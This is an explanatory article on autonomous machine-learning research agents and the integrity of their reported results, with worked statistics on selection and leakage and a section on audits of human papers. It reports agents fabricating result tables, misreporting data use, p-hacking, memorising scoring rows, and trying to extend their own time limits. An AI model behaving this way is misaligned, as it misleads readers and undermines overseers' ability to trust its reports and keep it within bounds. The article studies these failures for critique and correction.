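# Autonomous machine learning research agents and the integrity of their reported results

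## What research agents do and what a sound result requires

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments over many steps with little or no human help. It combines a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with software that lets the model read files, execute code and see the output. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this software the harness. They count a model as an agent when it works in a loop with tools and memory, rather than answering once. Most research agents work on machine learning, where experiments consist of code and need no laboratory.

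Most machine learning papers claim that a new method scores higher than an older one on some task. A reader who accepts this claim assumes that the score came from a run (one execution of an experiment), that the code in that run carried out the method the paper describes, and that the data used to compute the score played no part in building the method. The reader also assumes that the older method got an equal chance and that the authors disclosed how many other things they tried. Human teams break these conditions too, sometimes without noticing.

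### One research cycle, step by step

In an invented example, someone gives an agent a program that sorts photographs of birds into 20 species and asks for a more accurate one. The agent also gets a folder of 12,000 photographs, each labelled with the correct species. The program is a neural network, whose answers depend on millions of adjustable numbers. Training it means showing it labelled photographs and making small changes to those numbers until its answers improve.

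The photographs are split into three parts. The network learns from 10,000 of them, the training data. Another 1,000, the validation data, are used to compare versions of the program. The last 1,000, the test data, should stay untouched until the method is final. The split is needed because a network can memorise its training photographs, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. The validation score is a better guide, but it becomes less reliable as more versions are compared, because the version that scores best on the same 1,000 photographs does so partly by luck. Researchers call data held-out when they keep it away from training and method choice, and only held-out data can give a fair estimate of how the network will do on new photographs.

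The metric, or measure of success, is accuracy, the share of photographs that the program labels correctly. The existing program, which serves as the baseline, scores 84.0% on the test data. The standard error for an accuracy *p* on *n* photographs is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), here √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1000), or about 1.2 percentage points. Comparing two programs on the same photographs removes some of this noise but not all of it. Changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the photographs, also changes the score somewhat. One run at 84.9% is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

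The agent begins by reading the task, and its report can become inaccurate even at this step. If training on all the photographs takes too long, the agent may use only 3,000 of them and later write as though it had used the full set. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two open-source research agents an artificial classification task and found that both occasionally subsampled the data, or generated their own, without saying so in their papers.

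Next the agent proposes a method. Suppose it suggests giving rare species more weight during training, and the new version also trains for twice as long. Accuracy goes up, and the agent's paper attributes the gain to the weighting. The score may be real but the explanation wrong. The usual check is an ablation, which removes one component and repeats the run to see how much of the gain remains. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected this kind of fault in one paper by their own system, where a new "style adapter" for a language model may have helped only because it made the model bigger.

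The code may also not do what the paper describes. Another of that system's papers presented a network with two branches, one of which was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. The code discarded the enlargement, so that branch received an input no larger than the original. Lu and colleagues found the error by reading the program, and they warn that such mistakes are hard to catch.

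An agent running experiments has to deal with crashes, time limits and retries. When some experiments took too long, The AI Scientist tried to edit the code to extend its own time limit instead of making the experiments faster. In the bird example, if an agent trains its new method for three hours and the baseline for only one, both scores are genuine but the comparison is unfair.

Mistakes can occur even in reading the scores. The two-branch paper reported a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure.

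The agent then revises its method and repeats the process, perhaps thirty times. If it uses the test score to guide these revisions, it is choosing its method partly by using the test photographs, and the final score will be too high, by an amount that tends to grow with the number of attempts. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either of their two agents looked at test data during training. But both agents chose which experiments to report through an internal scoring step that had access to test results, and that step favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the validation results were weak.

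After thirty versions, the agent has to choose which results go into the table, so readers don't see most of the work. It then writes the paper from its notes and result files, and a language model can fill gaps in the notes with plausible inventions. The two-branch paper said the experiments ran on V100 graphics processors, but they ran on H100s, and the agent had no way of knowing which hardware it was using. The same paper's main results matched the experimental logs down to the rounding. Because a report can have an accurate main table and still contain invented details, checking one part does little to verify the rest.

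### Names for what goes wrong

Leakage occurs when information about the test data influences training or the choice of method and raises the measured score. It can happen by accident. Suppose a photographer took ten nearly identical shots of one heron, and a random split puts seven in the training data and three in the test data. The network gets those three right because it has memorised that heron. Luo and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for overlap between training and evaluation data. Some of The AI Scientist's ideas for language models involved a different kind of leakage. The model had to predict the next piece of text, but the modified code subtly gave it access to later text, which made its predictions look better than they were.

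Selective reporting means trying many runs, metrics or datasets and reporting the favourable ones without saying so. Suppose the agent trains its bird classifier with five seeds and gets 83.1, 83.8, 84.2, 84.4 and 86.0%. The mean is 84.3%, hardly distinguishable from the baseline, but the paper gives only the 86.0%, which is a real result but the best of the five. Luo and colleagues divide the practice by what the agent selects: easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), flattering metrics, or the best of the finished experiments, which they call post-hoc selection bias.

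Fabrication is the reporting of data, experiments or numbers that no run produced. In the bird paper, it might be a table of results for an ablation that was never run. An early version of The AI Scientist's instructions always required ablations and confidence intervals, and when the system had not collected those results, it sometimes made up the whole table. Lu and colleagues, who call this hallucination, fixed it by instructing the system to include only results it had directly observed. The case suggests that requiring completeness can itself lead a system to invent results.

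In misattribution, the reported number exists in the agent's files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. The 86.0% might be a validation score in a column headed "test", or the score of version 17 in a paper about version 22. Searching the logs for "86.0" won't reveal the error, because the number is there. Catching it requires provenance, a record that traces a reported number back to the run, code and data that produced it.

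Reward hacking is raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If the file names of the test photographs contain the bird species, an agent can submit a program that scores 100% by reading the file names without analyzing the images. This is also leakage. An agent that rewrites the scoring script to skip difficult photographs is reward hacking without leakage, because it learns nothing about the test data.

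None of these definitions settles whether the agent "knew". In the heron photograph example, the error is an honest bug if the agent writes a careless split, gets 86.0% and reports it, and nothing in its trace log (the step-by-step record of what it read, decided, executed and received) indicates that it came across the duplicates. It is a knowing misreport if the log shows that the agent discovered the duplicates and got 83.9% on a second run without them, but the paper still gives 86.0%. Both errors mislead the reader equally, but a bug calls for better code review, whereas a knowing misreport is a reason to distrust everything else the agent wrote about the project.

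An agent "knows" in this sense that a claim is false if it had read or written contrary information before making the claim. The test is imperfect because a model may fail to use a line that appeared much earlier in a long log, and it may reason in ways that it never writes down. The "3.3% improvement" is an unclear case. Both numbers appeared right beside the word "improvement", but Lu and colleagues list trouble comparing two magnitudes among the known weaknesses of the language models of the time, so the claim looks more like incompetence than deceit.

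### Three kinds of system

Some agents only try to improve a given score. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is any mechanism that scores a candidate's quality. The agent then proposes changes and keeps those that score better. AlphaEvolve does this by evolving programs and ranking them with task-specific tests. These agents write little prose that could misreport their results, so the main failures to look for are in the evaluation, namely reward hacking and leakage.

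Other agents investigate a given research question, such as whether weighting rare species helps and why. An agent can't answer such a question with a single score, so it has to choose comparisons and interpret them. In doing so, it may report results selectively or explain them incorrectly.

A third group of agents writes whole papers, and some also choose the research question. All the failures above can occur in their work. Fabrication and misattribution have the most opportunities to occur, because a paper contains hundreds of small factual statements that no evaluator scores.

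The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and academic partners, belongs to this last group. Its first version (2024) started from a small, working, human-written experiment, generated ideas for changing it, ran up to five rounds of experiments per idea, and then filled in a conference template section by section. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce and was graded by an automated reviewer. The system's developers advised against taking the papers' scientific content at face value and suggested treating them as hints for people to follow up.

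*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system that no longer uses human-written starting code. The system moves through four stages (prototype, tuning, main experiments, ablations) and tries many variants in each. A language model picks the best variant to carry forward, and the system reruns that variant with new seeds to obtain a mean and a spread. The reruns account for variation between seeds, but not for any advantage the variant gained from the data used to select it. The developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, which would have been enough for acceptance had people written it. To its credit, that paper reported that its own method did not help. When the developers read it themselves, they found inaccurate figure captions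 and possible overlap between datasets, in addition to the weaknesses the reviewers had listed.

Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) falls between systems that answer a set question and systems that produce a whole paper. A person supplies the idea, and the system returns code and a written report. It divides the work among several language-model agents with job titles such as "PhD" and "ML Engineer" that review literature, run experiments and write. People can step in at each stage or leave it to run alone. A language model scores competing versions of the experiment code from 0 to 1 on how closely the code and its output follow the plan, and keeps the highest-scoring versions. It is acting as an LLM judge, a language model that grades work against written criteria, and such judges can be generous. Automated reviewers gave the finished papers an average of 6.1 out of 10,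 while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

Agents of late 2026 are much more capable and less tied to a fixed sequence of phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives later OpenAI figures, which show that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Agents still need steering on longer work, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention.

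Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work of a frontier AI company into six categories, which OpenAI lists as deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. When OpenAI classified its agents' output by this scheme, high-level planning made up a minimal share. Most of these agents therefore work on questions that people set. Their reports often go to a colleague rather than a conference, and since an agent can start subagents of its own, the first reader of a result may be another agent. The error rates of the 2024 systems do not carry over to these agents, but a report can still depart from the work at the same points, because those points belong to the research cycle and not to any particular model.

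People act on these reports. At OpenAI they still judge which results to pursue and whether to scale a system up, but by mid-August 2026 the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and nobody can read all of that work closely. Outside readers have less information. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) searched the public record of 24 systems for artifacts, meaning the code, configuration files, result files and logs that a project leaves behind. Twenty of the 24 (83%) released code, though the study did not test whether it still works. Nine (38%) released the seeds or trace logs needed to reproduce a run. For the other 15, an outsider cannot repeat the exact run or see which attempts the agent left out, even if the code is public.

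## How repeated trials and leakage inflate a score

The best of many scores on one test set is high partly by luck, and the expected boost from luck depends on the number of tries.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose *n* methods all have no effect, so that their scores differ only by noise with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the highest score is

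E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the probability density of a score of *x*, and Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) is the chance that the other *n* − 1 scores all fall below it. The factor *n* appears because any of the methods could have the top score. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for ranked samples, and this formula is its top-score case. The formula gives about 1.54 standard deviations for 10 tries, 2.65 for 150 and 3.24 for 1,000.

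On a yes/no test with 1,000 items, a program that guesses has a true accuracy of 50% and a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or 1.58 percentage points. The best of ten guessing programs will score about 52.4% on average, and the best of 150 about 54.2%. A reader who sees only the best of the 150 would calculate that a guessing program scores that high about once in 250 tests, and would probably believe that this one does better than guessing. The same arithmetic applies to running one method with many seeds and keeping the best score, as some research agents have done.

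Related methods inflate the score less, because they tend to fail on the same items. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of 150 useless methods leads by about 2 points instead of 4.

Usually some of the methods do work, and then picking the top score is a sensible way to find a good one, but the score still overstates how good that method is. If true quality varies across methods with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², luck accounts on average for σ²/(σ²+τ²) of the winner's lead over the average method, or half the lead when the two variances are equal.

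Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that their best scores are biased upwards. Their agents searched for training methods that make language models less prone to faults such as deception, and the best score for each fault was the maximum over roughly 150 methods. They used a benchmark that the agents never saw to choose methods for further testing, and kept a separate behavioural audit as the final test. The chosen methods still beat the untrained model on almost every comparison in that audit, so the gains were real, though selection had exaggerated them.

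### Why hidden labels do not protect a test set

An agent that reads each score before designing its next attempt can extract much more from the test set than one that only picks the best of 150 finished methods. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a prediction contest whose entrants see their scores but never the correct labels. The attacker submits random lists of yes/no answers, discards those that score below 50%, and submits the majority vote of the rest. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than wrong on the test items, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

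On the 1,000-item test, about 75 of 150 random lists score above 50%, with an average of roughly 51.3%. Their majority vote scores about 58.6%, which is 8.6 points above chance and twice the inflation from picking the best single list. With 1,000 random lists, the vote reaches about 71%, against 55% for the best list. On new items, the vote is still right only about half the time. Hiding the labels doesn't prevent this because every score reveals a little about them. In general, the error from this attack grows with √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* test items, whereas for methods fixed in advance it grows only with √(log *k*/*n*).

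Reusing held-out data can inflate a score even if nobody intends it to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes of noise and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data and was large enough in both. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst used the same held-out data to confirm the correlations, which looks like good practice, and then to score the classifier.

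### Two ways to make held-out data last longer

Dwork and colleagues propose a program, Thresholdout, that answers an analyst's queries about held-out data without giving the analyst direct access to it. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed alone. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy averages, it stops answering queries.

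The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a set tolerance of the truth, even when each question depends on all the earlier answers. The guarantee ends once the number of questions on which the training data were misleading reaches a preset budget. It also assumes that the held-out examples are independent random draws from the population of interest and that the analyst has no other access to them. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but the constants are very large. For 150 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% risk of failure and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 58 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their noise experiment than the proof requires, and the method still prevented the false 63% with 10,000 held-out examples.

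Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism is simpler. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Because each release requires a clear improvement, there can be only a few, and they reveal little about the labels. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of each submission. The error in that score grows at most with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. Like Thresholdout, the Ladder assumes independent random test items, and its basic form also assumes one account per entrant.

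The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for small test sets. For 150 submissions on 1,000 items, the formula allows errors of more than 30 points, whatever the margin. But in a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance alone, while the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly.

The assumption that an entrant has only one account matters for research agents because they often work in parallel. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Five agents that query the same test set and pool their findings are in effect one entrant with five accounts.

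### How much agents overfit in practice

A method overfits when it fits chance patterns in one dataset that do not recur in others. Theory describes the worst case, and ordinary research usually overfits less. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the scores for a real contest with 1,785 submissions, they found little overfitting even under the ordinary leaderboard.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found the same with research agents. Their agents worked on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds each, seeing only a validation score after each attempt. Scores on the validation data and on untouched data stayed close throughout. The agents did equally well when told only whether their latest model had beaten the best so far. Bertran and colleagues attribute this to successful strategies being short lists of familiar choices, which leave little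 room to encode accidents of the validation set. When they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on validation data than on untouched data. Some of these tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately mislabelled examples, so the instruction was not the only cause.

An agent can also overfit badly through scores alone if it has little validation data. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It tried 34 methods on results from six models. The validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, but the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Six models is a very small validation set compared with most of Bertran and colleagues' sets, which had between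 5,000 and 50,000 examples.

A paper could report a nearly accurate final score and still be wrong about which changes produced it, because many of the accepted changes may not have been improvements. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a small language model propose changes to a classifier over 200 rounds, always accepting the change with the largest gain on the same 2,000 examples. Across 30 runs, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 examples not used in the search. The final classifiers were still 7.04 points better than the starting one, and the reused examples overstated the gain by only 0.43 points. When the search used 10,000 examples instead of 2,000, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points.

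Overfitting can also lead an agent to submit the wrong candidate. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning contests for agents. In those experiments, choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had already built better programs than the ones they submitted, though part of the gap is probably luck, because the best of many test scores is itself inflated.

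### Leakage

Luck shrinks as the test set grows, but leakage doesn't. Suppose a model has memorised a share *f* of the test items and gets all of those right, while its true accuracy on new items is *a*. Its measured accuracy is then

*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*

which is too high by *f*(1 − *a*). If the bird classifier has a true accuracy of 84% and has memorised 100 of its 1,000 test photographs, it will score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.84, or 85.6%. A gain of 1.6 points would pass for a modest improvement. At a true accuracy of 50% the same leak adds 5 points, and 84 memorised items are enough to match the expected luck of the best of 150 useless methods. Extra seeds won't reveal the problem, since every run benefits from the same leak.

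The formula assumes the memorised items are as hard as the others. If a model has memorised only items it would have got right anyway, the leak adds nothing to its score. If it has memorised the hardest ones, the leak adds more than the formula predicts.

Some leaks happen by accident when someone splits the data, but an agent can also create one. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that built software to detect and segment passages in recordings of Quran recitation. One agent kept its solutions general even when that lowered its score. Another, given the same task, memorised the rows used to score it. Each agent behaved consistently across its runs.

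### From inflated scores to false findings

Score inflation matters more when most ideas are bad. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, gives an example with 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. A test with 80% power detects 80 of the good ideas, and with a 5% false-positive rate it also passes 45 of the 900 bad ones. Of the 125 positive results, 80 (64%) are correct.

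If an agent tries each idea ten times independently and reports a success when any try passes, almost every good idea will pass, but a bad idea will also pass with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives the general formula for *n* separate teams studying the same question. One agent making *n* undisclosed tries has the same effect.

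| Undisclosed tries per idea | Good ideas that pass (of 100) | Bad ideas that pass (of 900) | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2 | 96 | 88 | 52% |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 22% |

These figures depend heavily on assuming that only 10% of ideas are good. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* points out that if about 55% are good, only 5% of positive results from a single try are wrong. This is a fair objection to Colquhoun's pessimism about science in general, but it is less reassuring when there are undisclosed tries. With ten tries per idea, a quarter of the positive results are wrong even if 55% of the ideas are good.

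Ten tries mislead readers far less if the agent reports them, because readers can then apply a threshold ten times stricter, 0.5% instead of 5%. About 44 bad ideas pass, along with nearly all the good ones if the noise is normally distributed, since each good idea has ten chances. Positive results are then right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than with a single try. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that a fresh replication would raise the figure further.

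### Whether automation changes the problem

People selected favourable results long before agents existed, but they could make fewer attempts. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that human time and expertise used to limit the number of plausible analyses, and that agents may now produce claims faster than anyone can verify them. In the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), experiments on AI agents are especially vulnerable to this selection because a trial costs cents and the researcher can vary the prompt, the model version, the retry policy and much else.

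Each choice can look proper on its own. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas and found that they reached divergent, often opposite, conclusions from the same data, in line with their assigned beliefs. Readers also can't count on agents to refrain from selecting results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to do so in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another, meaning that they searched for an analysis that gave a significant result.

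When runs take little compute, an agent can also use them to gather better evidence. Suppose an agent has 150 runs, none of its methods helps, and the noise comes from seeds. If it tried 150 methods once each, the best score would be expected to land 2.65 standard deviations above the true mean. If it tried 15 methods with ten seeds each and compared the averages, the best average would be expected to land only 0.55 of those standard deviations above it. Repetition on this scale is often necessary. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that a few attempts are enough to pick a good program from a coding agent's output, but ranking different agent set-ups takes tens of runs.

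However, running more seeds reduces only the noise that seeds cause. Every run uses the same 1,000 test photographs, so averaging the runs doesn't remove a lucky match between a method and those photographs. Removing it requires new labelled data, which often requires human work that cheap computing doesn't replace.

Researchers can also reset an agent and run it again, which they can't do with a person. *Inference after coding agents* uses such replays to detect selective reporting and correct the statistics for it. Miao and colleagues have agents sample and record many defensible analyses of one dataset, then use these to show how unusual a published result is. When they applied this method to a study in which 42 human teams had analysed the same immigration data, 13.5% of the teams' reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range.

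On balance, automation makes undisclosed selection worse, although it also makes selection easier to correct when it is disclosed. Disclosure depends on the records, and an agent can keep a complete log with very little effort. Yet most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed have released no such log.

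## How often human machine learning research fails to replicate

The failure rate of human machine learning research is the natural yardstick for agents, but researchers have measured it in several incompatible ways.

### Leakage across seventeen fields

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews of published work from fields that use machine learning as a tool, such as medicine, law and computer security. Reviewers found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for known faults rather than drawing a random sample, so their count shows how widespread the problem is but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

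They distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from failing to separate training data from test data: researchers have no test set, prepare both sets together, use both to choose input variables, or leave duplicates in both. A fifth type is an input variable that reveals the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the other three types, the test doesn't match the question the researchers want to answer. The training data may come from a later date than the test data, the same patient may appear in both, or the test set may be an unrepresentative sample, such as one without borderline cases.

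Their main case is the prediction of civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), far outperformed logistic regression, a statistical method many decades old. Kapoor and Narayanan reran four papers that made this claim and found leakage in every one. One team, for example, had filled gaps in its records using the training and test data together, so the test records were no longer independent of the training records. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression. Discovering this required the papers' data and code.

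### Seeds, then and now

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) is the classic demonstration of how much seeds matter. It studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. Many papers of the time reported averages of five runs or fewer.

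Seven years later, noise was causing similar trouble in research on language models that solve mathematics problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 33 small models on six sets of problems, all with the same software and type of processor. Some were starting models, and the rest were versions that other teams had trained further. They used either reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger model. The tests included the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition exam. Each edition has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points.

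The table shows some of their AIME results as the average percentage of problems solved over ten seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds.

| Model | How it was made | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill 1.5B | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill 1.5B | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
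| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Starting model | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Starting model | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| OpenThinker 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

Open-RS3's score fell the most. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, the model's developers, Dang and Ngo (2025), reported 46.7% on the 2024 exam. The re-evaluation measured 29.7%, which is 17 points lower and only one point above the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain for any of the three Open-RS models. Of the models trained from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR showed a large improvement that held up across the tests.

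A single run can establish little here because scores vary so much between seeds. If the noise is normally distributed, comparing one run of Open-RS3 with one run of its starting model would put Open-RS3 ahead by ten points or more about 9% of the time. The same comparison for DeepScaleR would put it behind its starting model about 15% of the time, although its gain is real. Averaged over ten seeds, DeepScaleR's lead is 8.3 points, more than three times its standard error.

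Averaging over seeds doesn't remove differences between laboratories. The same model's score on the 2024 exam varied by up to 8 points between five computing clusters. Changing the evaluation software lowered another model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%, and leaving out the prompt format a model had learned in training usually lowered its score. A team that measures its own model but copies the baseline's score from another paper can therefore report a gain that comes entirely from differences in set-up.

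Some gains did not carry over from one exam to the next. LIMR beat its starting model by 10 points on the 2024 problems but fell slightly behind it on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to the older exam. The 2025 exam is also harder, which could shrink a real gain, but OpenThinker gained about 18 points on both. In general, supervised fine-tuning held up well, and reinforcement learning did improve models that had not already learned from a larger model's solutions. The re-evaluation therefore removed most of the reported gains in one popular part of the field, but it didn't overturn the whole field's progress.

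These figures probably understate the noise in the original research. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models without retraining them, so their seeds affected only how a model answered. Henderson and colleagues had varied the training seeds, which are another source of random variation.

### What the 2026 audits found

Peer review rarely catches such problems, because reviewers seldom have time to rerun experiments. Awards also offer limited assurance. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, lists prominent papers that other researchers publicly contested, including one that won an outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an annual venue for replication studies, but its *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists only 16 accepted papers. Coding agents now make it possible to check hundreds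 of papers at once.

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of submissions. SAI's agents downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims. Two Chinese press accounts agree that the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only 8, but they disagree about the total number of papers. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026) counts 105 completed reproductions, which makes the shares 32% and 8%. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) counts 92 papers with at least five testable claims, which makes them 37% and 9%. The first account also lists 104 papers with public code, one fewer than the number of reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims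 in only a minority of papers under either total, but the exact percentages are provisional.

According to 程, the 58 papers at or below the 40% mark could not be reproduced. That group can include both a paper with a third of its claims confirmed and one whose code never ran, and the label doesn't separate papers that are wrong from papers that nobody managed to check. The median paper had 28 to 30% of its claims reproduced. The median rose to between 42 and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, so a large part of the apparent failure was due to unfinished checking. SAI estimates that rerunning a typical paper in full would cost about $8,900, and that one paper would cost nearly $2.2 million.

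The remaining failures were of several kinds. Some papers had missing files, incomplete instructions, or code that relied on other software that no longer worked with it. Four used models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, even if the original results were correct. In other cases the code ran but its results did not match the paper's. Neither account gives the number of these mismatches, which matters most for judging whether published results are true.

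An auditor can find discrepancies in a paper's public files but can't always determine their cause. One paper said its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. Unless the team uploaded the wrong version, the paper's main selling point was false. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its public code contained neither the judge nor any script that could compute the scores. The team may have forgotten to upload a file or may have invented the table, and an auditor can't tell which from the code.

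The 64 papers without public code are hard to classify too, because some had nothing to run. For example, the first paper in papers.cool's *ICML.2026*, a list of the 168 orals, has theorems as its main results.

A second project covered far more papers in much less depth. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, invited the public to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An LLM judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It judged 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so some of the verdicts must reflect the reproduction attempt rather than the paper.

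Many attempts had very little computing power. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked. Ighomena's entry in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* concerned a paper's claim that its system for recommending AI agents to users would work on an unfamiliar marketplace of agents. The test was five mathematics problems given to a language model, which solved four. Ighomena labelled the attempt toy-scale but still called the result consistent in direction with the paper's claim, although the attempt had not tested that claim.

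The best sample of ordinary papers comes from *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues. They drew 100 experimental papers at random from the main track of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and had an agent compare each paper with its code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of them. It raised 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Only 8% of papers had code that the agent could find for every result it tried to trace. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect, so the discrepancies are mostly real. Most are missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and its code, which prevent a reader from confirming a result but don't show that it is wrong.

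Checkers that read only the text produce even higher figures. 程 describes one, based on the language model GPT-5, that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading venues. More than half of the errors were in mathematics or formulas, and many would not affect any experiment. About 31% of the NeurIPS papers had an error serious enough to affect how readers interpret the results. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of 316 sampled flags, but as *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* points out, this measures the checker's precision, not how common errors are.

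### Whether agents are worse than people

These figures show that human papers are not an error-free baseline for agents. They can't be used to judge whether agents are better or worse, because audits of the two groups have measured different things.

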